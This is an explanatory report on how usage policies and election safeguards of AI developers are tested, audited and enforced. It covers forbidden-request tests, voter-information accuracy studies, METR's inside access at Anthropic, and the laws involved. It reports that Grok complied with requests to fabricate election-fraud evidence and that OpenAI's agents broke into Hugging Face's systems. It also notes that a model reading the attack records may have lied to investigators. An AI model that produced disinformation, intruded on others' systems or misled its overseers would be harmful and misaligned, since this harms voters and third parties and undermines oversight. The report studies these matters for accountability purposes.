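Store searches work best when a rule needs no interpretation. OpenAI requires GPTs that use outside services to link to a privacy policy, though it doesn't review the contents, according to *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025). A dead link is easy to score and hard for the developer to dispute. That study found accessible policies for 92 of 109 outside domains, and one GPT had a placeholder address in place of the link. *Do No Harm?* (2026) found accessible policies for only 73 of 170 medical GPTs that used outside services. The lower figure doesn't prove a decline, because the first study counted domains and the second counted GPTs.

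### Reporting a violation and checking for disclosure

Rodriguez and colleagues emailed their evidence to OpenAI. Five days later OpenAI expressed interest and asked them to report each GPT through a public form. The researchers considered this unworkable for so many GPTs. Two weeks after that exchange, seven of the reported GPTs had disappeared from the store. The researchers don't say how many they reported, so readers can't calculate a removal rate, and builders, rather than OpenAI, may have removed some of the seven.

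A reviewer who repeats this test should log when and how they filed each report, any acknowledgement, the decision, and whether the product is still available after a fixed period. The reports should concern real violations, because invented ones waste the time of the people handling them. Filing some from personal accounts also helps, since a company may treat a university research team better than a member of the public.

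The results would show how quickly companies correct a factual error about a candidate. So far, outsiders have mainly asked companies about this by letter, as two members of Congress did in May 2026 when they wrote to seven companies (Rep. Lawler's office, 2026).

Checking disclosure is simpler in principle, since a tester can open a product as a new customer and record whether a notice says that the chatbot is an AI. But the tester also needs to know which developer's policy applies. A shop whose chatbot has no notice has broken Anthropic's policy if the chatbot runs on Claude, but OpenAI's usage policies have no equivalent rule, and the shop may not have to name the model. Testers can avoid this problem by choosing products whose model developer is publicly known, such as those of customers the developer names in its advertising. These customers probably comply more often than average,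 so the results would understate how often notices are missing.

### Asking for what the policy forbids

In a forbidden-request test, the tester writes requests that the policy plainly prohibits, sends them to the product and counts how often the product complies. Before the 2024 US election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate gave 40 such prompts to each of four image generators for its report *Fake Image Factories*. The tools produced election disinformation in 41 percent of the 160 attempts.

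Developers run these tests too. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes one with 600 prompts, 300 harmful and 300 legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time, making one mistake. The legitimate half matters because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. In longer simulated conversations modelled on the tactics of influence operations, the scores fell to 94 percent for Opus and 90 percent for Sonnet.

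A tester can't simply reuse these prompts on another company's product, because the same answer could comply with one company's policy and violate another's. For example, Anthropic treats creating campaign content as a legitimate request, while OpenAI prohibits campaign messaging at scale.

A perfect score on 300 harmful requests also establishes less than it seems to. Suppose the model actually fails 1 percent of the time. The chance that it passes 300 independent tests in a row is

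0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the true failure rate were 1 percent, about one tester in 20 would see no failures in 300 tests. When 300 tests turn up no failures, statisticians therefore put the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 percent. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 10,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but 300 tests can't establish that. The upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests without a failure, so bringing it down to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000.

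The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the requests the product will receive. Three hundred variations on ten ideas provide less information than 300 different ideas. People who want to misuse a model tend to try again after a refusal, which a test of single requests doesn't capture.

### What the companies promised for the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were an unusually good opportunity for reviewers to compare policy with practice, because three developers had published election plans and several groups had tested those developers' chatbots.

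Anthropic said in April that Claude.ai would show a banner directing people with voting questions to TurboVote, a service of the nonprofit Democracy Works. In September, Richardson (2026) announced in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that Google was adding polling places, registration deadlines and other official data to its AI search features and the Gemini app. OpenAI reported in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on October 20, that ChatGPT now used Democracy Works data and linked to official sources. OpenAI had also begun turning requests for images of election interference into cartoons so that nobody would mistake them for photographs. All three companies draw on Democracy Works, so a mistake by the nonprofit could reach users of all three.

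States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on common voter questions. It collected 497 answers from six states in autumn 2025 and another 402, almost all from three states, in January and February 2026. It counted an answer as inaccurate if any checkable claim was wrong according to official state websites. The error rate fell from 8.2 percent to zero for ChatGPT and from 6.9 percent to zero for Google.

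Some of this improvement is probably real, but the second round covered different questions and fewer states. In addition, at least 79 of its 402 answers were only lists of links, which contain no claims that could be wrong. That leaves at most 323 written answers. Even if these were independent, the upper bound on the combined error rate would be about 0.9 percent.

Many of the accurate answers were also incomplete. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in 39.4 percent of its answers, and Google did so in 55.6 percent of its written summaries. ChatGPT left declared candidates for governor off its list 88.9 percent of the time, although the published percentages suggest this was 16 of only 18 answers.

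*Introducing NewsBench*, from the AI-evaluation startup Forum AI, describes a broader test. Forum AI put 3,136 prompts on news and current affairs to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and xAI's Grok, and collected 12,542 answers. It adjusted its AI judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86 percent of the time, then had them score the answers for accuracy, neutrality and sources. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of the election answers contained a factual error, and that Grok's rate was almost 52 percent.

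The headline figure, that 90 percent of election answers were flawed, counts any answer with a factual error, a partisan lean or a poor choice of source, so it is a poor guide to how many voters got a wrong fact. Readers also can't reconstruct it from the post. Across all topics, about 30 percent of answers had factual errors, almost a quarter failed on neutrality and 15 percent cited foreign state media, so at most about 70 percent had any of these faults. Election answers must have done much worse on bias or sources, but the post doesn't give those rates. Anthropic reasonably asked to see the underlying data.

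| Company | Promise | What earlier tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (April 24) | A banner on Claude.ai that points voters to TurboVote | Forum AI: factual errors in 41% of Claude's answers on all topics |
| Google (September 9) | Official voting data in AI search features and Gemini | States United: 55.6% of written summaries mentioned the state election site; Forum AI: errors in 25% of Gemini's answers on all topics |
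| OpenAI (October 20) | Democracy Works data in ChatGPT, with links to official sources | States United: 39.4% of answers mentioned the state election site; Forum AI: errors in 9% of ChatGPT's answers on all topics |

States United finished testing in February and Forum AI published in May, months before Google and OpenAI reported their new features. So neither test can show whether those two companies kept their promises, but someone who asks the same questions again could use both as baselines.

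A third test, from June, supports part of Forum AI's ranking. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 15 practical voting questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish. Analysts compared the answers with a reference they had prepared from official sources. In English, 89 percent of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were accurate and complete, compared with 84 percent for Gemini and 61 to 66 percent for the other four, including Claude. With 150 English answers per model, chance could explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but not the gap between those two and the rest. Across all six models, 12 percent of English answers were outdated or wrong, and Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

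Every model did worse in Spanish, where 55 percent of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71 percent in English. A reviewer who tests only in English would miss the difference.

### When is a wrong answer a breach of policy?

Anthropic's usage policy forbids people from using Claude to spread misleading information about voting. If a voter asks an honest question and Claude gives the wrong registration deadline, it has served the voter badly, but nobody has broken that rule.

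A promise about the product is different because the company can break it by itself. Since October 20, a ChatGPT answer that gives a voter the right deadline but no official link has fallen short of what OpenAI described. An answer that includes the link meets that part of the promise even if its deadline is wrong, which may do the voter more harm. Testers should therefore score each answer separately for accuracy and for whether it keeps the promise.

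Outsiders can't test a developer's compliance with a policy it hasn't published, so reviewers should report a missing policy as a separate finding. In tests published in August 2026, the Brennan Center asked chatbots to write a hundred prompts for producing fake evidence of election fraud. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center said that most chatbots refused but Grok complied, after first responding that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) also found no clear election policy at xAI, Grok's developer. Grok's behavior was the worst in the test, but it may not have breached any published election rule.

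A company's texts sometimes contradict each other. OpenAI's election statement prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" but lets campaigns use ChatGPT for internal briefings and everyday writing. Bernard noticed that its formal policy banned any use for political campaigning, and the November 2026 version still prohibits campaigning. A campaign worker who drafts an internal briefing with ChatGPT is following the statement but apparently violating the policy, so the tester has to record which text the test applies.

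Some errors aren't the developer's fault. The Brennan Center found that one in three answers contained a broken link or misleading citation, but Norden explained that many of the broken links led to government pages the current administration had taken down.

### What enforcement figures can prove

On June 17, 2026, a group of 24 civil-society organizations wrote to technology companies about the midterms. In Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), they acknowledged that some companies might already have suitable rules, "but policies are not enough". They asked companies to implement the rules effectively and to publish, before and after the vote, figures on election-related problems found and actions taken, broken down by how the company learned of the problem, the rule involved, the type of issue and the language. They also asked how many voting questions users had put to each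 service.

Neither Google's September statement nor OpenAI's October update contains such figures. Both describe enforcement in general terms, such as restricting or closing accounts.

Outsiders can't calculate an enforcement rate from the number of bans alone. A developer that bans 10,000 accounts for election abuse has caught half the violators if 20,000 accounts broke the rules, but only 1 percent if a million did. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but that number alone doesn't show whether it caught most violators or a small share of them.

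The figures in the letter would be an improvement because readers could see what share of *detected* violations led to action, but they wouldn't show how many violations the company missed. To estimate that, the company would have to review a random sample of conversations and publish the share that broke the rules. Outsiders can't do this because they can't see the conversations. The closest they can get is to list every visible violation in a public store on one day and check a month later how many remain.

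Critics of AI companies sometimes leave out the total too. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported 39 major errors by chatbots in the first five months of a 2026 trial, but not how many questions it had asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate. The examples are still useful, especially the fake photographs that several models accepted as real.

Two reviewers can also grade the same behavior in opposite ways. The civil-society letter recommended that chatbots not answer questions about when, where and how to vote, and instead send people to official or trusted nonpartisan sources. In February 2026, four months before the letter, Google began replacing many election summaries with plain lists of links, which is close to what the letter recommended. States United treated the change as a loss for voters and scored the lists as never mentioning a state election site, although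 they contained on average one or two links to state government sites. Voters who already know what they need may prefer the links, while others need the explanation.

### Why a fair test is difficult

Google switched to links partway through States United's second round. The researchers wanted to compare an anonymous user with an account with a history of reading election-skeptic material. But they collected all 79 answers for that account after the switch, so they couldn't separate the effect of the account from that of the new format. They asked Google's AI why the change was made, and its answer mentioned making search more profitable. States United treated this as the company's own explanation, but a chatbot can easily make up claims about its maker's motives.

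Companies often object that testers used the wrong version of the product. Full Fact sent its questions through the API, and both OpenAI and Google replied that most people don't use their chatbots this way. The objection is fair, and de la Fuente and colleagues, who also used the API for five of their six models, warn that it may lack safeguards found in the consumer product. For example, Anthropic's voting banner appears on Claude.ai, so an API test cannot detect it. But API tests are informative about third-party products, whose developers start from the same API.

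Google also told Full Fact that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. By then Full Fact had published its articles on those claims, and in its own trial, chatbots had corrected themselves by citing such articles. The retest therefore doesn't show how Gemini would have answered on the first day, when people most needed to know.

Even when a reviewer tests the right product, it can give different answers to the same question. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once per model, state and language, from a clean start, whereas real users have saved histories and ask follow-up questions. To detect changes in particular answers, a reviewer with a small budget would do better to ask 30 questions five times each than 150 questions once, though more questions are better for estimating an overall error rate. Either way, the reviewer should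 save the date, the product version, the type of account and the full answer.

### Legal protection for testers

Researchers can break the rules they are studying by running a test. OpenAI offers no API access to the GPTs in its store, so Rodriguez and colleagues used a script to operate the ChatGPT website and kept within its message limits. OpenAI's consumer terms have prohibited extracting output automatically, so even a careful study like this may violate them. A company can end such a test by closing the researchers' account.

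US law protects testers only in part. Since May 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy defines such research as work on security flaws, which may not include checking whether a chatbot gives correct voting information or role-plays as a girlfriend. It also doesn't prevent a company from suing for breach of contract. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption to the law against bypassing digital locks that would have covered research on bias and other harms in generative AI.

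In March 2024, more than a hundred researchers asked AI companies for a voluntary "safe harbor", a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. This would help most with forbidden-request tests, in which the researcher asks for prohibited material and so looks just like an abuser to an automated monitor. Someone who types ordinary voter questions into a public chatbot runs much less risk of being banned or sued.

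## What can audits, regulators and courts see that outside reviewers cannot?

After Rodriguez and colleagues reported rule-breaking chatbots to OpenAI, seven disappeared from the GPT Store, but the researchers couldn't tell who had removed them. OpenAI's own records would show that. Auditors, regulators and courts can sometimes get such records. So far, though, most of the access they have gained concerns severe risks rather than usage policies or deployers.

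### What the records would show

Suppose a teenager reports a harmful answer from Snapchat's My AI to Snap. OpenAI's public policies don't require Snap to forward the report, but Snap's contract with OpenAI might. If Snap did forward it, OpenAI's complaint log would show how long the report waited and what the person handling it decided. Comparing staffing records with the backlog would show whether OpenAI employs enough people to read such reports, as the Center for American Progress recommended. Enforcement logs could separate deployers from individual users, which Anthropic's published totals for banned accounts don't do.

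Incident records are harder to replace with public evidence, because outsiders often don't know that anything went wrong. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that month an eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. Nobody had recorded the fault, so an auditor who read the company's files during those months might not have found it either and would have had to test the classifier.

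In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publishing more can't by itself solve this problem, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors with deep access to check a company's claims and compare what it does with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The proposed audits cover misuse and harms such as the facilitation of self-harm, so they could examine how a developer enforces its usage policy.

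The paper grades audits on four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, which the paper recommends soon for the leading developers, the auditor sees more internal information and relies less on the company's statements. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. Several of the 48 authors work for organizations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the auditing market they recommend, but they are frank about how little today's audits can guarantee.

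### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best recent example of inside access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and does not concern usage policies. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

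METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

In August, Anthropic told the public in a risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought the public would have learned more from a figure of about two than from a statement that it was below two.

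Anthropic's public sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. An outside reviewer could have compared every version of the public text without finding the problem, because the text omitted the company's own doubt. The disagreement was also narrower than it sounds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

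Access also helps a reviewer recognize weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the same section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR found problems with the survey's sample size and framing.

In the November assessment, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is good practice for any reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions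 made the work harder to check.

The terms of access determine what an evaluator may tell the public, and METR's terms changed several times that autumn. For its September evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit, and METR approved the final text. In October, Anthropic could veto a review of another part of the August report, though Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

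A newer arrangement gives METR more freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture, according to a Ukrainian-language report by Syzov (2026). METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

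METR still depends on the company's cooperation. For the November assessment, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or that it provided meaningful oversight. Unlike METR, regulators and courts can compel a company to hand over evidence.

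### When a published promise is false

US law bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and if it matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

A voluntary policy can have legal consequences. If a developer claims to review every user report within two days but leaves most of them unread, the claim could be deceptive. A clause saying the developer "may" suspend violators commits it to almost nothing, so the clause can hardly be false. Deception law is easiest to apply to precise promises, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep policies vague.

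The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, according to the CBS News story *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to the Axios story *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The FTC uses subpoenas to gather evidence, and issuing one doesn't establish that a company did anything wrong. The agency generally keeps this evidence confidential, so the public may learn little unless it brings a case or announces a settlement.

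Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press' October 2026 article *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections". If the cases go ahead, the states can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. That could reveal what OpenAI knew about the risks to children when it made its claims, which outside reviewers cannot learn from the usage policy.

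Private plaintiffs can use the same tools. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a class action now alleges the breach violated a computer-fraud law. The New York Times had already reported some internal evidence about OpenAI's security, including company emails and staff concerns that had gone unheeded months before the breach.

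Courts are slow, though, and a judge may keep documents sealed. A settlement can end the case before outsiders see them. It may also impose new duties, as OpenAI's restructuring agreement with California did.

### Which laws reach usage policies?

| Law | Main subject | Effect on usage policies and deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception law | Misleading claims to consumers | Covers claims about either, if they matter to consumers |
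| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Developers must publish general restrictions on use; sets no terms for deployers |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | Severe risks from frontier models | Little direct effect |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, among others | Businesses that build on a model must receive its usage policy |

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to have a safety framework for catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Harmful answers to teenagers would almost certainly not count, even if thousands of teenagers received them.

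SB 53's only requirement on usage policies is that a developer releasing a new frontier model publish its intended uses, any generally applicable restrictions on use, and a way for people to contact the developer. This overlaps with two of the Center for American Progress' interests, but a contact address is much less than a report button in every third-party product. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It has no such rule for a developer's claims about everyday enforcement, so those fall under ordinary deception law.

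New York and Illinois have followed California's example, and both of their laws take effect on January 1, 2027. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in July 2026 in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These audits could become a model for checking usage policies, but a good result under a law about severe risks won't show that a developer answers its users' complaints.

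The EU AI Act does more for businesses that build a model into their own products. It calls them "downstream providers" and reserves "deployer" for whoever uses the finished system. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give downstream providers up-to-date documentation covering the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, licence and technical means of integration. For models already on the market by then, developers have until August 2027 to comply, and many open-source models are exempt.

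This partly meets the think tank's request for better documentation, but a developer can comply by handing over a weak usage policy, and it doesn't have to give end users a way to report problems. The documentation also goes to businesses rather than the public, so a reviewer may need a deployer to share it.

The European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching these duties only since August 2, 2026, so it is too early to judge how well they work. The EU has also set up a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, appointed on June 1, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). If the panel warns that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, the Commission can use its investigative powers. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

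### The case for verification in California

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out the "trust but verify" approach behind SB 53. It cited the tobacco industry, which misled the public despite the available evidence, and concluded that transparency needs independent verification. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a robust requirement for outside verification, the state might enforce the law only against fairly egregious violations.

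*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, is more positive. It says that if lawmakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, serious harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, and public bodies check the claims.

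California still has to settle which companies the law should cover, how specific their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. A state agency won't learn much from vague reports, even if it receives hundreds of them. Singer and colleagues also want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and get enough information about serious incidents.

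### Who will audit the White House signatories?

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed safety commitments at the White House. Amazon and Microsoft, which the Center for American Progress also reviewed, did not sign. The signatories promised independent audits, as well as internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball. The agreement resembles the 2023 commitments in that respect.

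The signatories have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' December 2026 story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so early audits may have to use standards that the company or its auditor has chosen.

The companies are to hire the auditors, so they will presumably also choose and pay them. Companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, but those firms work to established standards and have their own regulator. Anthropic has already named METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. It would help if every signatory published its auditor's name,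 fee and other business with the company.

It is also unclear what the public will see. Duball describes internal progress reports to an independent board committee but mentions no duty to publish them. A useful public summary would at least identify the promises the auditor checked, the records it saw and any requests the company refused. If the audits cover only dangerous capabilities and hacking by models, most of the think tank's 2024 questions will remain unanswered.

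### Objections to inside access

Companies can fairly object to publishing everything an auditor sees, because some of it may be trade secrets. Details of how Anthropic trains its models could help a competitor, and if they helped every developer go faster, the audit would add to the risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Others want elected officials to see more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), for example, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz backed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

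The objection is much weaker for usage policies. A competitor can't train a better model by learning how many complaints OpenAI received from users of third-party products, or how many it answered within a week. Contracts with deployers contain prices and other sensitive terms, but an auditor could, without naming anyone, report how many require the deployer to forward complaints.

Audits carry security and privacy risks, because every additional person with access to a model's weights or safeguards is another possible source of a leak, and complaint logs can contain intimate conversations. An auditor can limit these risks by working on the company's premises and letting only a few people see the most sensitive material. The auditor may not need the most dangerous access, since METR did its November work without using the unreleased models. The company can remove names and contact details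 from complaint logs before the auditor sees them, though the text of a conversation may still identify someone.

METR also investigated the Hugging Face attack and spent about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, according to TNW. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The work took six days instead of the planned two.

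Most audits of usage policies could be far smaller. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's time, or roughly half a year, and an auditor of complaint handling could work from a sample. Suppose the auditor reads 400 complaints drawn at random and checks whether the company dealt with each one on time. The 95 percent margin of error is at most

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) ≈ 0.05

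If a company handled 70 percent of the sampled complaints on time, the share for all its complaints is probably between 65 and 75 percent. That estimate is precise enough to disprove a claim that it handles nearly all of them on time. But the auditor must choose the sample, because the company could leave out its worst cases.

**Auditor capture.** An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and may also depend on the company for tools. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI was the company under investigation, but it also supplied free credits and the main tool, a model that read the evidence. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model reading the evidence had "lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture".

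People also move between the companies and the organizations that study them. Singer and colleagues disclose that one member of their writing group now works at Anthropic and a member of their advisory group has joined OpenAI. Another writer went to the California Office of Emergency Services, the agency that receives incident reports under SB 53. The disclosures don't show that anyone softened the report, and governments need people who know the subject. But a company may find it hard to hire an expert auditor with no ties to the industry.

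Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, disclosure of financial ties, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the US body that oversees accounting firms, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. California's legislature took a step in this direction in August 2026 by passing SB 813, under which the state would certify independent verification organizations by January 2028. Certification can exclude incompetent auditors, but it doesn't remove the incentive to please a client. A regulator could remove that incentive by assigning auditors to developers and paying them from a fee charged to every developer.
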